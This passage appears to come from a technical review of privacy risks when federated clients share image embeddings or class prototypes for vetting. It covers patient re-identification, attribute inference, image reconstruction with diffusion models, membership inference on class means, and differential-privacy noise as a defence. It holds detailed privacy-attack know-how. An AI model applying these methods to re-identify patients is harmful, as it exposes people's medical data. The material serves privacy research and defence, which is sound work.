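The paper's text gives a rate above 89% for SAM-Med3D on MIRIAD, which contradicts its table. MIRIAD is easier partly because it has fewer patients and more scans of each, some only two weeks apart. The high rates don't seem to depend on modern encoders, since Bajar and colleagues got 75.0% and 99.9% from just 15 hand-picked anatomical measurements. Any good description of a brain will record some of the ways it differs from other brains.

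The test made the attacker's task easier in one way. Every scan had at least one true match in the pool, so the nearest neighbour had a good chance of being right. If a server holds a scan of someone who never visited the client's hospital, it will still find a nearest neighbour and have to decide whether that neighbour is near enough to count as a match. The percentages above don't measure how often it would wrongly accept one.

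Researchers also disagree about how different an attacker's image can be from a client's and still match it. According to Bajar and colleagues, Nebbia and colleagues reported in 2025 that embeddings of eye images and chest X-rays could be used to retrieve other images of the same patient. Engelmann and colleagues replied that near-identical images explained the result. That reply weakens the claim that encoders capture identity, but it is less reassuring for a client, because an attacker who has a near-identical image can still find its match in the list.

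### Reading attributes off single embeddings

In attribute inference, the attacker applies a classifier trained on embeddings of other images to each embedding in the client's list. The attacker doesn't need a picture of the target.

Bajar and colleagues predicted patients' sex this way, using a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and keeping each patient's scans on the same side of the train-test split. The most revealing encoder gave balanced accuracies of 90.9% and 95.5% on the two collections, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker's scans came from the same collection as the targets, so an attacker with scans from other hospitals would probably do somewhat worse.

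The encoders ranked quite differently for predicting sex than for matching patients. AnatCL was the best for matching patients but the worst for predicting sex, at 67.7% and 69.5%. SAM-Med3D was the worst for matching but reached 86.3% and 88.5% for sex. A client that chose its encoder to prevent one attack could easily make the other more effective.

These accuracies overstate what the embedding adds if the label already gives the attribute away. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, separate the two with an example from chest X-rays. Clinicians share embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attacker wants to know which patients have a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. Since doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, the diagnosis alone is a good clue. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with a tube who have the diagnosis,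 and $\pi_0$ the share among patients without one. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can achieve an AUC of

$$\frac12 + \frac{|\pi_1 - \pi_0|}{2}$$

If the shares were 60% and 10%, for example, the label alone would give a score of 0.75. An attack on the embeddings that scored 0.75 might then have gained nothing from them. A better test measures how well the attacker can tell which patients have a tube among those with the same diagnosis, where the label doesn't help. This applies directly to FedEDAuth, whose clients also submit the labels.

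One defence is to erase the attribute from the embeddings before sending them. LEACE, a standard method, shifts the embeddings so that the two groups (tube and no tube) have the same mean, which prevents any linear classifier from detecting the attribute in the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues applied it to face photographs and chest X-rays. On the X-rays, the attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though one attack on the erased embeddings did worse than guessing from the diagnosis. On the faces, this kind of leak remained with all four encoders they tried.

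They also prove that no eraser can fix this without a cost. Suppose an eraser makes the tube and no-tube groups have equal means within each diagnosis. Write $m_1$ for the mean embedding of patients with the diagnosis and $m_0$ for that of patients without it. The mean over all tube patients is then $\pi_1 m_1 + (1-\pi_1)m_0$, and likewise for the others with $\pi_0$, so the two groups differ overall by

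$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

If the diagnosis and the tube are associated, the first factor isn't zero, so the overall means can match only if $m_1 = m_0$, meaning the two diagnoses have the same mean embedding. That would ruin a linear diagnostic model. It would also ruin part of the vetting, because a client could swap all its labels without moving either class mean.

He and colleagues therefore suggest equalising the groups only within each diagnosis and accepting what the diagnosis itself reveals. This is sensible for attributes identified in advance, since fitting the eraser requires labels for them. However, a non-linear classifier may still detect the attribute, and the lookup attack is almost unaffected. An attacker who knows the eraser can also apply it to the candidate image. Askari and Golnari similarly found, for attacks on trained classifiers, that erasing demographic information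 a linear model could detect left membership leakage unchanged.

### Rebuilding images: the FedPFT experiment

The attacker may also try to recover pictures it has never seen. In 2024, Beitollahi and colleagues ran an experiment that compared several kinds of submission under one attack. The experiment is old by the standards of image generation, but that comparison is still useful. They wanted to show that the Gaussian mixtures clients send in their system, FedPFT, are safer than the embeddings themselves.

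The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs (32 by 32 pixels) of things like ships and frogs. The attacker held the 50,000 training images and the victim held the 10,000 test images. The attacker embedded its own images and trained a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to produce an image from its embedding. It then gave the model the victim's embeddings. When the victim shared mixtures instead, the attacker drew artificial embeddings from them, as the FedPFT server does, and gave those to the model.

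Three measures compare each original with its reconstruction:

- PSNR, in decibels, is based on the average squared difference between pixels, and higher is closer. At 16.5 the typical error is about 15% of the full brightness range, and at 14.7 it is about 18%.
- LPIPS passes both pictures through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses, which agrees better with human judgement than comparing pixels does. Lower is closer.
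- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Identical images score 1.

| What the attacker used | PSNR | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | 16.5 | 0.257 | 0.535 |
| Embeddings drawn from mixtures | 14.7 | 0.423 | 0.508 |
| The same, with differential privacy | 14.6 | 0.511 | 0.483 |
| The attacker's own training images | 14.7 | 0.389 | 0.500 |

The last row is the baseline, in which the attacker generates nothing and offers its 50,000 training images as "reconstructions". Each victim image is compared with the closest of them. Any large collection of small photographs will contain some that resemble the victim's, such as a white boat on blue water. The mixtures do no better than this baseline on PSNR, slightly better on SSIM and slightly worse on LPIPS, so this attack recovered almost nothing from them. Raw embeddings beat the baseline clearly on LPIPS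 and by nearly two decibels on PSNR.

All these scores cover only the best 1% of the test images, or 90 pictures. (There were 9,000 because Beitollahi and colleagues first removed the 1,000 that most resembled a training image, some of which the model had memorised.) They chose the 90 by comparing reconstructions with the originals, which a real attacker can't do. This is a reasonable way to test whether anyone is exposed at all, because a client can't know beforehand whether its images will be among those reconstructed best. But it makes the typical reconstruction look much better than it is.

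For raw embeddings, they also reported results averaged over all embeddings and results for a more realistic selection. To make this selection, the attacker generated ten pictures from each embedding and kept the 1% of embeddings whose pictures were most alike, on the theory that consistent pictures are probably accurate. The table shows the SSIM for two encoders, ResNet-50 (used above) and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

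| Reconstructions counted | ResNet-50 | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,000 | 0.168 | 0.276 |
| The attacker's pick of 90 | 0.358 | 0.579 |
| The 90 closest to the originals | 0.535 | 0.674 |

So the attacker can partly tell which reconstructions are good, especially with the second encoder, which also leaks more overall. With FedPFT's mixtures, the last figure for that encoder fell from 0.674 to 0.497, about the same as the baseline.

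Two papers draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers, perhaps because they differ in which images they count. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) also reconstructs CIFAR-10 images from shared features, finds an average SSIM below 0.17, and suggests that sharing features may reduce exposure. Beitollahi and colleagues got almost exactly the same average from raw embeddings, but called them vulnerable because of the best reconstructions. The encoders and attacks differ, so the agreement is partly a coincidence, but a low average doesn't show that every image is safe.

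Two details make FedPFT's own protection less certain. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so even with ten clouds per class, each cloud would summarise about 100 images. Each of the example client's clouds would summarise only four or five, and the attack might work much better on them. The differential privacy row is also for $\varepsilon = 10$, at which the formal guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000. The paper's accuracy experiments used a much stricter $\varepsilon = 1$, but they set $\delta$ to one over the number of images in the class, and it should be far smaller.

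*Foundation Models Meet Federated Learning* (Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, describes the method as resilient against reconstruction attacks. But an attacker who can't rebuild an image may still be able to recognise it, just as police can't draw a face from a fingerprint but can identify a person whose print they already have. Reconstructions from the ResNet-50 embeddings were poor on average, yet the lookup attack would find every one of the images. Mixtures prevent an exact lookup unless a cloud has shrunk around a single image, but averages can still leak membership, as the next section explains.

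### Diffusion models and full sets of tokens

Image generators have improved a great deal since then. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, without training it for the attack. The method starts from random noise and removes it step by step, as the generator normally does. At each step, it estimates the finished picture, runs that estimate through the victim's encoder, and compares the result with the intercepted features. It then adjusts the picture to reduce the difference, which brings it closer to the private original while the generator keeps it looking like a photograph.

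DRAG attacked two widely used vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, at layers 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 (the last). Earlier attacks worked well on the shallow layers but mostly failed at the last. At layer 12 of CLIP, DRAG had an average LPIPS of 0.186 (lower means a closer match to the original image), compared with 0.579 for the best earlier method. For DINOv2, the figures were 0.144 and 0.408. The test used only 30 photographs, but the gap is so large that the small sample hardly matters.

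DRAG doesn't show that a FedEDAuth server could do the same, because DRAG used far more numbers per image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and produces a separate list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. For a 224-by-224 image, this version of CLIP produces 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 151,296 numbers, slightly more than the 150,528 in the image itself. FedEDAuth's clients send one embedding per image, which would be 768 numbers if it were the size of one of these tokens.

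The tokens also preserve the layout of the image. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) tested this in Gemma 3, a model that handles images and text, by covering one patch at a time. Covering a patch mostly changed the token at the same position, so an attacker can rebuild each patch from its own token. Lei and colleagues found that shuffling the tokens defeated two older attacks and made DRAG less effective, though some of its pictures still kept key features. A single embedding for the whole image has no such position-by-position record. It may still contain enough information to produce a picture of the right kind of thing in roughly the right style, but with only 768 numbers, much of the detail has to come from the generator.

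The attack also needs a generator trained on similar images. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on bedrooms, the LPIPS at CLIP's last layer rose from 0.186 to 0.494. This may be one reason medical images have so far been harder to reconstruct. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain*, presented at ICML 2026, covers sixteen encoders and seven datasets of X-rays, tissue slides and eye images. Current methods for turning embeddings back into images produced nothing recognisable in any of the three fields, and the paper rates the present risk as low. However, the attacker in that study first had to recover the embeddings from a trained model, whereas a vetting server receives the exact embeddings. Better medical image generators would presumably help attackers too.

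### Protecting the embeddings

*TrustCLIP* tries to remove the details that a generator needs. It adds a small network $P$ after the frozen encoder, which starts out by passing features through unchanged. Training then adjusts it to keep a task accurate while spoiling the pictures made by an image generator that takes CLIP features as input. The quantity it minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

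where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the attacker's reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets how much privacy counts.

On photographs of 397 kinds of scene, the defence lowered classification accuracy only from 83.4% to about 83%. It raised the distance between originals and reconstructions from 0.21 to 0.80 on DreamSim, a scale that reflects human judgements of similarity. Random noise that moved the features equally far did worse on both measures, with a distance of 0.64 and an accuracy of 12.5%. The defence also remained effective when the attacker retrained its generator on the protected features. Retraining raised PSNR, which is higher for closer reconstructions, from 10.6 to 11.0, compared with 13.6 for unprotected features.

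This is good evidence against one kind of reconstruction, but the other attacks mostly still work. An attacker with a copy of $P$ can apply it to a candidate image and look up the result as before. And if the client wanted to hide the type of scene, predicting it with 83% accuracy is itself a successful attribute attack.

It might also make vetting worse. The features lose fine detail, and in a version that answers questions about images, scores fell by 14.5% on counting and 12.2% on reading text. The poison in the FedEDAuth experiment was a set of faint scratches, which a network trained to discard whatever its main task doesn't need could easily remove. The poisoned images would then look clean to the server. One could also train $P$ to preserve signs of poisoning, but only of the kinds someone had thought of.

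Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *FedHypeVAE*, avoid sending embeddings altogether. Each client trains a small generative model that can produce artificial embeddings resembling its own. A shared network, called a hypernetwork, supplies most of that model's parameters from a short code that the client keeps private. To improve the shared network, a client computes how each training example would change it (the gradient), limits the size of every such change to $C$, averages them, and adds noise in proportion to $C$:

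$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \operatorname{clip}(\nabla, C) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Here $B$ is a batch of examples. No single example can move the average far, so the noise can hide whether that example was included. This is differentially private training. Unlike *TrustCLIP*, it limits both membership attacks and reconstruction, provided that the client's total $\varepsilon$ over all rounds is small enough.

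The artificial embeddings seem useful. On abdominal CT scans divided evenly among clients, classifiers reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for an earlier private system in which all clients shared one generator. On skin images the advantage was 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs.

Gupta and Sethi designed the system to give hospitals more training data, though, and it is poorly suited to vetting. After training, the server produces its artificial embeddings from one neutral code that represents the clients collectively. If one client's data were full of scratched chips, some of these embeddings might resemble those of scratched chips, but the server couldn't trace them to that client.

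## What a class mean reveals about who is in it

The server can compute FedEDAuth's mean shift from a client's class means alone. A client that submits only these also defeats the lookup attack, because no submitted vector is the embedding of a single image. Averaging over dozens or thousands of records seems to hide each one, and geneticists generally believed this about DNA data until 2008.

### Finding one person in pooled DNA

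Human genomes differ at millions of single-letter positions called SNPs. At each SNP a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, so the person's value is 0, 0.5 or 1. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, tried to detect a known person in a mixture of many people's DNA, where a laboratory can measure only the average value at each SNP. Let $Y_j$ be the person's value at SNP $j$, $M_j$ the average in the mixture, and $P_j$ the average in a reference population of similar ancestry. They computed

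$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

which is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. If $P_j = 0.30$, $M_j = 0.31$ and $Y_j = 1$, then $D_j = 0.70 - 0.69 = 0.01$. On its own this is worthless as evidence, because any group of people will differ a little from the reference population by chance. Homer and colleagues therefore averaged $D_j$ over all the SNPs and divided the result by its standard error.

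In the laboratory, the researchers mixed equal amounts of DNA from 41 people in one sample and from 47 in another. They then diluted some of this with DNA from 184 others, until each of the original people contributed about 1% of the total or less. The test identified every contributor they looked for in these mixtures and wrongly flagged nobody. In simulations, 50,000 SNPs were enough to detect someone whose DNA made up a thousandth of the mixture. In mixtures of only two people, the test also wrongly flagged the contributors' parents and children.

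The experiments used physical mixtures, but published averages are the same kind of data without the laboratory noise. Studies that compared the genomes of patients and healthy people often published the averages for each group. Anyone with a person's genome could therefore test whether that person was in the patient group and so had the disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2008) removed such averages from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute did the same. Researchers could still get the data if they applied and promised to keep it confidential.

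NIH knew of no misuse of the averages, and ten years later it still knew of none. On 1 November 2018, NIH (2018) announced that it would reopen access to them for most studies. It explained in *Access to Genomic Summary Results* that the benefits to research were large and the risk to participants low, but it kept extra protection for studies of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits.

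This history is only partly reassuring for vetting. The attack needs the target's own data, and few people have a copy of someone else's genome. But a vetting server needs almost no compute to embed any image it holds.

### Why many weak clues add up

Suppose each coordinate of an embedding has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the population. Including a typical record in an average of $n$ records moves each coordinate of the average by about $1/n$ towards that record's value. Each coordinate of the average also varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ by chance. The ratio of the shift to the chance variation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.15 for a class of 45 images, which is far too small to detect in one coordinate.

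But the attacker has the record, so it knows which way the record would pull every coordinate. It can multiply each coordinate of the average by the record's value there and add up the products. If the coordinates vary independently, the record's pulls add up to about $d/n$ over $d$ coordinates. The chance variations partly cancel, and their total is only about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The ratio is now

$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

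With 768 coordinates and 45 records, this is 4.1. For 50,000 independent SNPs and 1,000 people it would be about 7, even though the ratio for a single SNP is 0.03. (Neighbouring SNPs are correlated, so the real figure is lower.)

Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) explain the same thing geometrically in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*. Every group's average deviates somewhat from the population average, and each member's record contributes to that deviation, so it points partly in the same direction. A non-member's record is nearly always close to perpendicular to the deviation, because the two are unrelated and the space has many dimensions.

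### Distorting the average

One might hope to stop the attack by rounding the average or otherwise making it less exact. In 2015, Dwork, Smith and colleagues showed in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* that this often fails. Their attacker has the target's record $y$, a single record $z$ from some other member of the population, and the distorted average $q$, with all values between −1 and 1. It concludes that the target is in the dataset if

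$$\langle y, q\rangle - \langle z, q\rangle > \sqrt{8d\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\langle y, q\rangle$ is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products and $\delta$ is the false positive rate the attacker will accept. The second record shows how strongly $q$ resembles an ordinary member of the population.

The attack works however the averages were distorted, as long as they stay roughly accurate. To reliably cancel each record's influence on the averages, the person distorting them would have to know the true population average, and could then publish that without using the data at all.

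An attacker who knows this little needs roughly $n^2$ coordinates, and in general is guaranteed to identify only at least one member. For a class of 45 images, $n^2$ is 2,025, so embeddings of 768 numbers are too short even if we ignore the theorem's constants. The attacker needs far fewer coordinates when the averages are more accurate. If the error in each coordinate is $\alpha$ and the attacker has about $1/\alpha^2$ reference records, it needs only about $\alpha^2 n^2$ coordinates. An exact class mean differs from the population mean by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate, which lowers the requirement to about $n$ coordinates, and the example client's embeddings have 17 times that many.

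From these results we can estimate roughly when an attack becomes possible, but not how likely it is to succeed against a particular image, or how well it works on real prototypes with noise added, which the next section covers.

### The best test for one record

Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, work out the success rate for a particular record when the client submits an exact mean. Let $z$ be the target's embedding, $\hat\mu$ the submitted mean of $n$ embeddings, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance of that class in the population. The attacker considers two possibilities:

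- If the target is not in the class, $\hat\mu$ is an average of $n$ random embeddings. It scatters around $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma/n$.
- If the target is in the class, one of the $n$ terms is $z$ itself. This moves the centre of the scatter to $\mu + (z-\mu)/n$ and leaves its size almost unchanged.

The attacker asks how much more probable the observed $\hat\mu$ is in the second case than in the first. A classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no other test catches more members at the same false positive rate. If both scatters are bell-shaped, most of the terms cancel when we take the logarithm of the ratio, which leaves

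$$\ell = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu-\mu) - \frac{1}{2n}\,(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The first term measures how far the client's mean leans towards the target. The second subtracts half the lean that the target's presence would cause. This is essentially the earlier sum of products, corrected for the spread and correlation of the coordinates.

The success rate depends on a single number, which Azize and Basu call the leakage score:

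$$m = \frac{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{n}$$

The numerator is the target's squared Mahalanobis distance from the class centre. When the target is absent, the first term of $\ell$ has mean 0 and variance $m$. When the target is present, its mean is $m$ and its variance is still about $m$. So $\ell$ follows a bell curve centred on $-m/2$ or $+m/2$, with standard deviation $\sqrt{m}$ in both cases. If the attacker answers "member" whenever $\ell$ is positive, each centre is $\sqrt{m}/2$ standard deviations from the threshold. Writing $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, we get

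$$\text{advantage} = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt{m}}{2}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{\sqrt{m}}{2}\right) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt{m}}{2}\right) - 1$$

The middle expression is the one in the paper, and the last follows because the bell curve is symmetric.

Azize and Basu prove this for coordinates that vary independently, in the limit where $n$ and $d$ are both large. The attacker must know $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and have the target's exact embedding. In their simulations with 1,000 records of 5,000 binary coordinates each, the scores behaved as predicted. Members were much easier to tell from non-members when the target was the most unusual record possible than when it was the most ordinary.

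### How exposure depends on the size of the class

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a record averages exactly $d$ over the population, so a typical image has $m = d/n$. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the formula gives these results:

| Images in the class | Leakage score $m$ | Advantage | Members caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 17 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.077 | 0.11 | 2% |

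Against a class of 45, then, the ideal attack on the mean works nearly as well as looking up the image in a full list of embeddings. Sending class means instead of the full list, which reduces the submission from 68,352 numbers to 1,536, would hardly have protected the example client. Against a class of 10,000, the attack on the mean is only a little better than guessing, whereas the lookup attack works equally well on a list of any length.

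The protection grows slowly with class size. Once $m$ is small, the advantage falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a client needs four times as many images to halve it. To keep the advantage for a typical image below 0.1, the class would need about 12,000 images. Few hospitals have that many scans of a single condition.

Like the lookup attack, a successful attack on a mean also reveals the label, because the client computes a separate mean for each class.

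### Why real attacks do worse

The table assumes that all 768 directions in the embedding are equally useful to the attacker. Real embeddings are strongly correlated, with most of their variation in a few directions and very little in many others. This wouldn't matter if the attacker knew the covariance perfectly, because it could rotate the embeddings to remove the correlation and rescale each direction by its spread. A direction with tiny variance would then be as useful as any other.

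In practice the attacker has to estimate these tiny variances, and dividing by a bad estimate of a tiny number can give a very large error. Low-variance directions are also sensitive to small changes in the image. Re-saving an image at a slightly different quality might barely move its embedding in the main directions but move it several standard deviations in a low-variance one. An attacker would therefore ignore many of these directions, or at least give them less weight.

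Suppose, for illustration, that only 50 directions remain useful. The real number depends on the encoder, the images and the attacker's reference data. A typical image in a class of 45 then has $m = 50/45 \approx 1.1$. The advantage drops from 0.96 to about 0.40, and the attack identifies 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In a class of 1,000, the advantage is about 0.09.

An attack with an advantage of 0.40 is still serious if the server already suspects that a particular person was a patient at the client's hospital. It is less useful for searching a collection of 10,000 images, because at a 1% false positive rate it would catch four or five members and wrongly flag about 100 non-members.

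#### What the attacker must know about the population

*The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies how many reference records an attacker needs. An attacker who doesn't know the mean can estimate it from $r$ reference images, which by a rough calculation divides $m$ by about $1 + n/r$. With 1,000 reference images, the loss is minor for a class of 45, around 4%. For a class of 10,000, $m$ would fall by a factor of 11, so large clients are somewhat better protected when the attacker has few reference images.

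The covariance is much harder to learn. The obvious attack estimates it first, which takes about as many reference records as the embedding has dimensions, roughly 768 here. Haghifam and colleagues prove that if a client with $n$ records also adds noise, an attacker who doesn't know the covariance may need far more than $n$ reference records, sometimes as many as $n^2$. Existing attacks typically use only about $n$ and can't benefit from more, so Haghifam and colleagues warn that tests based on these attacks may underestimate how much a well-informed attacker could learn.

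A vetting server that runs FedEDAuth's outlier test is a well-informed attacker, since it already has a mean and covariance for each class. Making its reference set larger or more representative will improve both the vetting and the membership attack.

#### Unusual clients and inexact copies

The attack also assumes that the client's images come from the population that the attacker has studied, which is why Homer and colleagues had to match their reference population to the mixture's ancestry. If a hospital treats mostly elderly patients, its class mean will lean towards elderly patients in general, and the test will tend to flag any elderly person's scan, whether or not they were ever a patient there. The server would learn something about the hospital but could easily be wrong about the individual. It could correct for this with other data from the same hospital or a very similar one.

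The attacker may also have only a different picture of the target. Azize and Basu calculate the effect of this too. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two embeddings as seen from the class centre, after correcting for the covariance. The advantage becomes

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}\,|\cos\theta|}{2}\right) - 1$$

where $m$ is the leakage score of the image the client really holds. If $\cos\theta = 0.5$, the advantage in the 50-direction case falls from 0.40 to 0.21. With all 768 directions, it would fall only from 0.96 to 0.70. So the attack degrades gradually as the picture gets less similar, whereas a lookup that requires a near-exact match fails abruptly. The same effect explains why Homer's test flagged relatives, since a parent's genome points partly in the same direction as the child's.

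#### When the attacker can do better

The formula applies to an attacker who tests one record at a time and doesn't know who else is in the class. An attacker who knows the other 44 images can multiply the mean by 45, subtract their embeddings, and obtain the last embedding exactly. A server that doesn't know which images are in the class, but holds a large collection containing all 45, could in principle search for the 45 whose average embedding matches the submitted mean.

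Covariances make the attack much stronger. Gaucher and colleagues point out that estimating a covariance is essentially estimating the mean of the products of pairs of coordinates, and there are $d(d+1)/2$ such products. With 50 useful directions, that adds 1,275 numbers per class. For a class of 1,000 images, a typical image's leakage score would rise from 0.05 to about 1.3, and the advantage from 0.09 to roughly 0.4. This estimate is rough because it treats the products as if they varied independently. Still, it suggests that a client with a thousand images per class could send its means at fairly low risk but should be more cautious about sending its covariances.

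### The most suspicious records are also the most exposed

Lodge and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance to flag outliers, and Azize and Basu's leakage score is the square of that distance divided by the size of the class. An honest client's unusual records are therefore both the most likely to make it look like an attacker and the easiest for the server to detect in the client's class mean. Neither paper makes or tests this inference, which holds to the extent that the server uses the same mean and covariance to flag outliers and to detect records.

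In the earlier example of a class of 45 images with 50 useful directions, FedEDAuth's 99% cut-off is a squared distance of about 76 if the embeddings are roughly bell-shaped.

| Record | Squared distance | Advantage | Caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50 | 0.40 | 10% |
| At the outlier cut-off | 76 | 0.48 | 15% |
| Twice as far out as a typical record | 200 | 0.71 | 41% |

A record that is barely an outlier is not much more exposed than a typical one, but one twice as far from the centre is four times as likely to be detected at a low false positive rate. In a hospital, such a record might be the scan of a patient with an unusual body or a rare complication, who may have more reason than most to want privacy.

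*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) gives older evidence of a similar pattern in trained models. Long and colleagues attacked classifiers that had not overfitted, meaning they did about as well on new data as on their training data. Earlier attacks did poorly on such models. Long and colleagues searched for outliers, which they expected to leave the clearest traces, and attacked only those. From 20,000 images of handwritten digits, they picked 16 they considered vulnerable. In about 74% of the models they tested, they could infer the presence of these images in the training data with 93% precision.

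They also found that an unusual record is exposed only if few other records would have influenced the model similarly. Otherwise, the attacker can't tell which of them was in the training data. The same is true of a class mean. One strange scan among 45 ordinary ones is exposed, because few other images would pull the mean in that direction. If a distributor stocks a single maker's chips, every chip may be far from the class centre, but the chips resemble each other and pull the mean the same way, so the server would struggle to tell which particular chips were in the dataset.

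A client could protect its most unusual records by leaving them out of the mean. That would also make an honest client less likely to fail the vetting, but the server couldn't distinguish that client from a poisoner who left out altered images to hide them.

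## Class prototypes with added noise: privacy against detection

The exact mean of a small class exposes the images used to compute it. A client can still send means safely if it first adds random noise, in an amount set by differential privacy. This noise protects each image even in a small class, but in a class of 45 images it also hides most poisoning from the server. In a class of 1,000, the client gets the same protection and the server can still clearly detect heavy poisoning.

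### FedProto: sending class means instead of models

Researchers first had clients share prototypes to train models, not to vet clients. *FedProto* (Tan, Long and colleagues, 2021) introduced a system in which clients never exchange model parameters. In each round, every client runs its images through its own encoder and computes a prototype for each class it holds. The server combines the clients' prototypes for each class, giving more weight to clients with more images, and sends the global prototypes back. Each client then trains its model to classify its own images correctly while keeping its prototypes close to the global ones. Over many rounds, the clients' encoders learn to place a handwritten 4 in roughly the same region of the embedding space, even if the encoders have different designs and some clients have no images of a 7.

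Sharing prototypes takes very little communication. For handwritten digits, each class prototype has 50 numbers, while the model has 21,500 parameters. The method also works well when clients hold different classes. On CIFAR-10, with 20 clients each holding about three classes and about 100 images per class, FedProto reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for federated averaging.

Tan and colleagues argue that prototypes naturally protect privacy because averaging is "an irreversible process", and because an attacker can't reconstruct the raw data without the clients' models. They did not test either argument with an attack. Nobody can recover 100 embeddings from their average alone, but the DNA studies showed that membership attacks don't require recovering individual records. The second argument fails in a vetting system because the server has the encoder.

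### How much noise to add

The standard recipe has three steps. The client first clips each embedding $z$, which means shrinking it to length $R$ if it is longer:

$$\bar z = z \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{R}{\lVert z\rVert}\right)$$

It then averages the $n$ clipped embeddings in the class, and finally adds independent bell-shaped noise to every coordinate of the average.

Clipping limits the influence of any one image. The most that replacing an image can do is turn an embedding of length $R$ into one of the same length pointing the opposite way, which moves the average by $2R/n$. The noise has to be large compared with that. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the classical formula for its standard deviation when $\varepsilon$ is below 1:

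$$\sigma = \frac{2R}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the second factor is 5.38. With $R = 1$, each coordinate gets noise of about 0.24 in a class of 45 and about 0.011 in a class of 1,000. For an embedding with 768 coordinates, the noise vector in the class of 45 has a length of about 6.6, while the mean it hides has a length of at most 1.

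The noise gives strong protection. Even if an attacker knows the other 44 images and the target's exact embedding, the target's presence moves the submission by at most $1/5.38$, or 0.19, standard deviations of the noise. The best possible attack has a membership advantage of about 0.07 and catches 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. As a class grows, the noise shrinks at the same rate as each image's influence, so this limit is the same for classes of every size, unlike the leakage score of an exact mean.

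The recipe assumes that a replaced image stays in the same class and that the class size is public, so it doesn't protect the label counts. It also protects only the prototypes it is applied to. In *FedDP-PALD* (2026), a system for generating artificial medical images, clients send noisy prototypes after several rounds of ordinary training, and the paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not extend to the model updates from those rounds. The same limit applies to a vetted client, which sends its model updates soon after its prototypes.

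Sending several prototypes per class means adding more noise to each one. If a client splits 45 images into three groups of 15, each group's mean needs three times as much noise as the mean of all 45 would. If the groups come from clustering, replacing one image can also change which cluster other images belong to, so several means change at once. *FedDP-PALD* avoids this by dividing each class into fixed groups.

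### A membership attack on noisy prototypes

In *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked FedProto's prototypes with and without this noise. They used three benchmarks, each with four clients whose images differ in style. Digits combines four collections of numerals, and Office-Caltech contains pictures of objects from four sources. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Each client had a vision transformer with frozen weights and small trainable layers called adapters. Training lasted 20 rounds, and $\varepsilon$ covered all of them together.

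In the membership attack, the attacker embeds a candidate image $x$ and measures the squared distance from the embedding to the client's prototype $p$ for the image's class. The smaller this distance, the more likely the attacker considers the image to be a member.

| Benchmark | AUC, no noise | AUC, $\varepsilon = 2$ | AUC, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Caught at 1% FPR, no noise | Caught at 1% FPR, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
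|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.609 | 0.578 | 0.553 | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| PACS | 0.564 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Office-Caltech | 0.673 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 3.0% | 0.4% |

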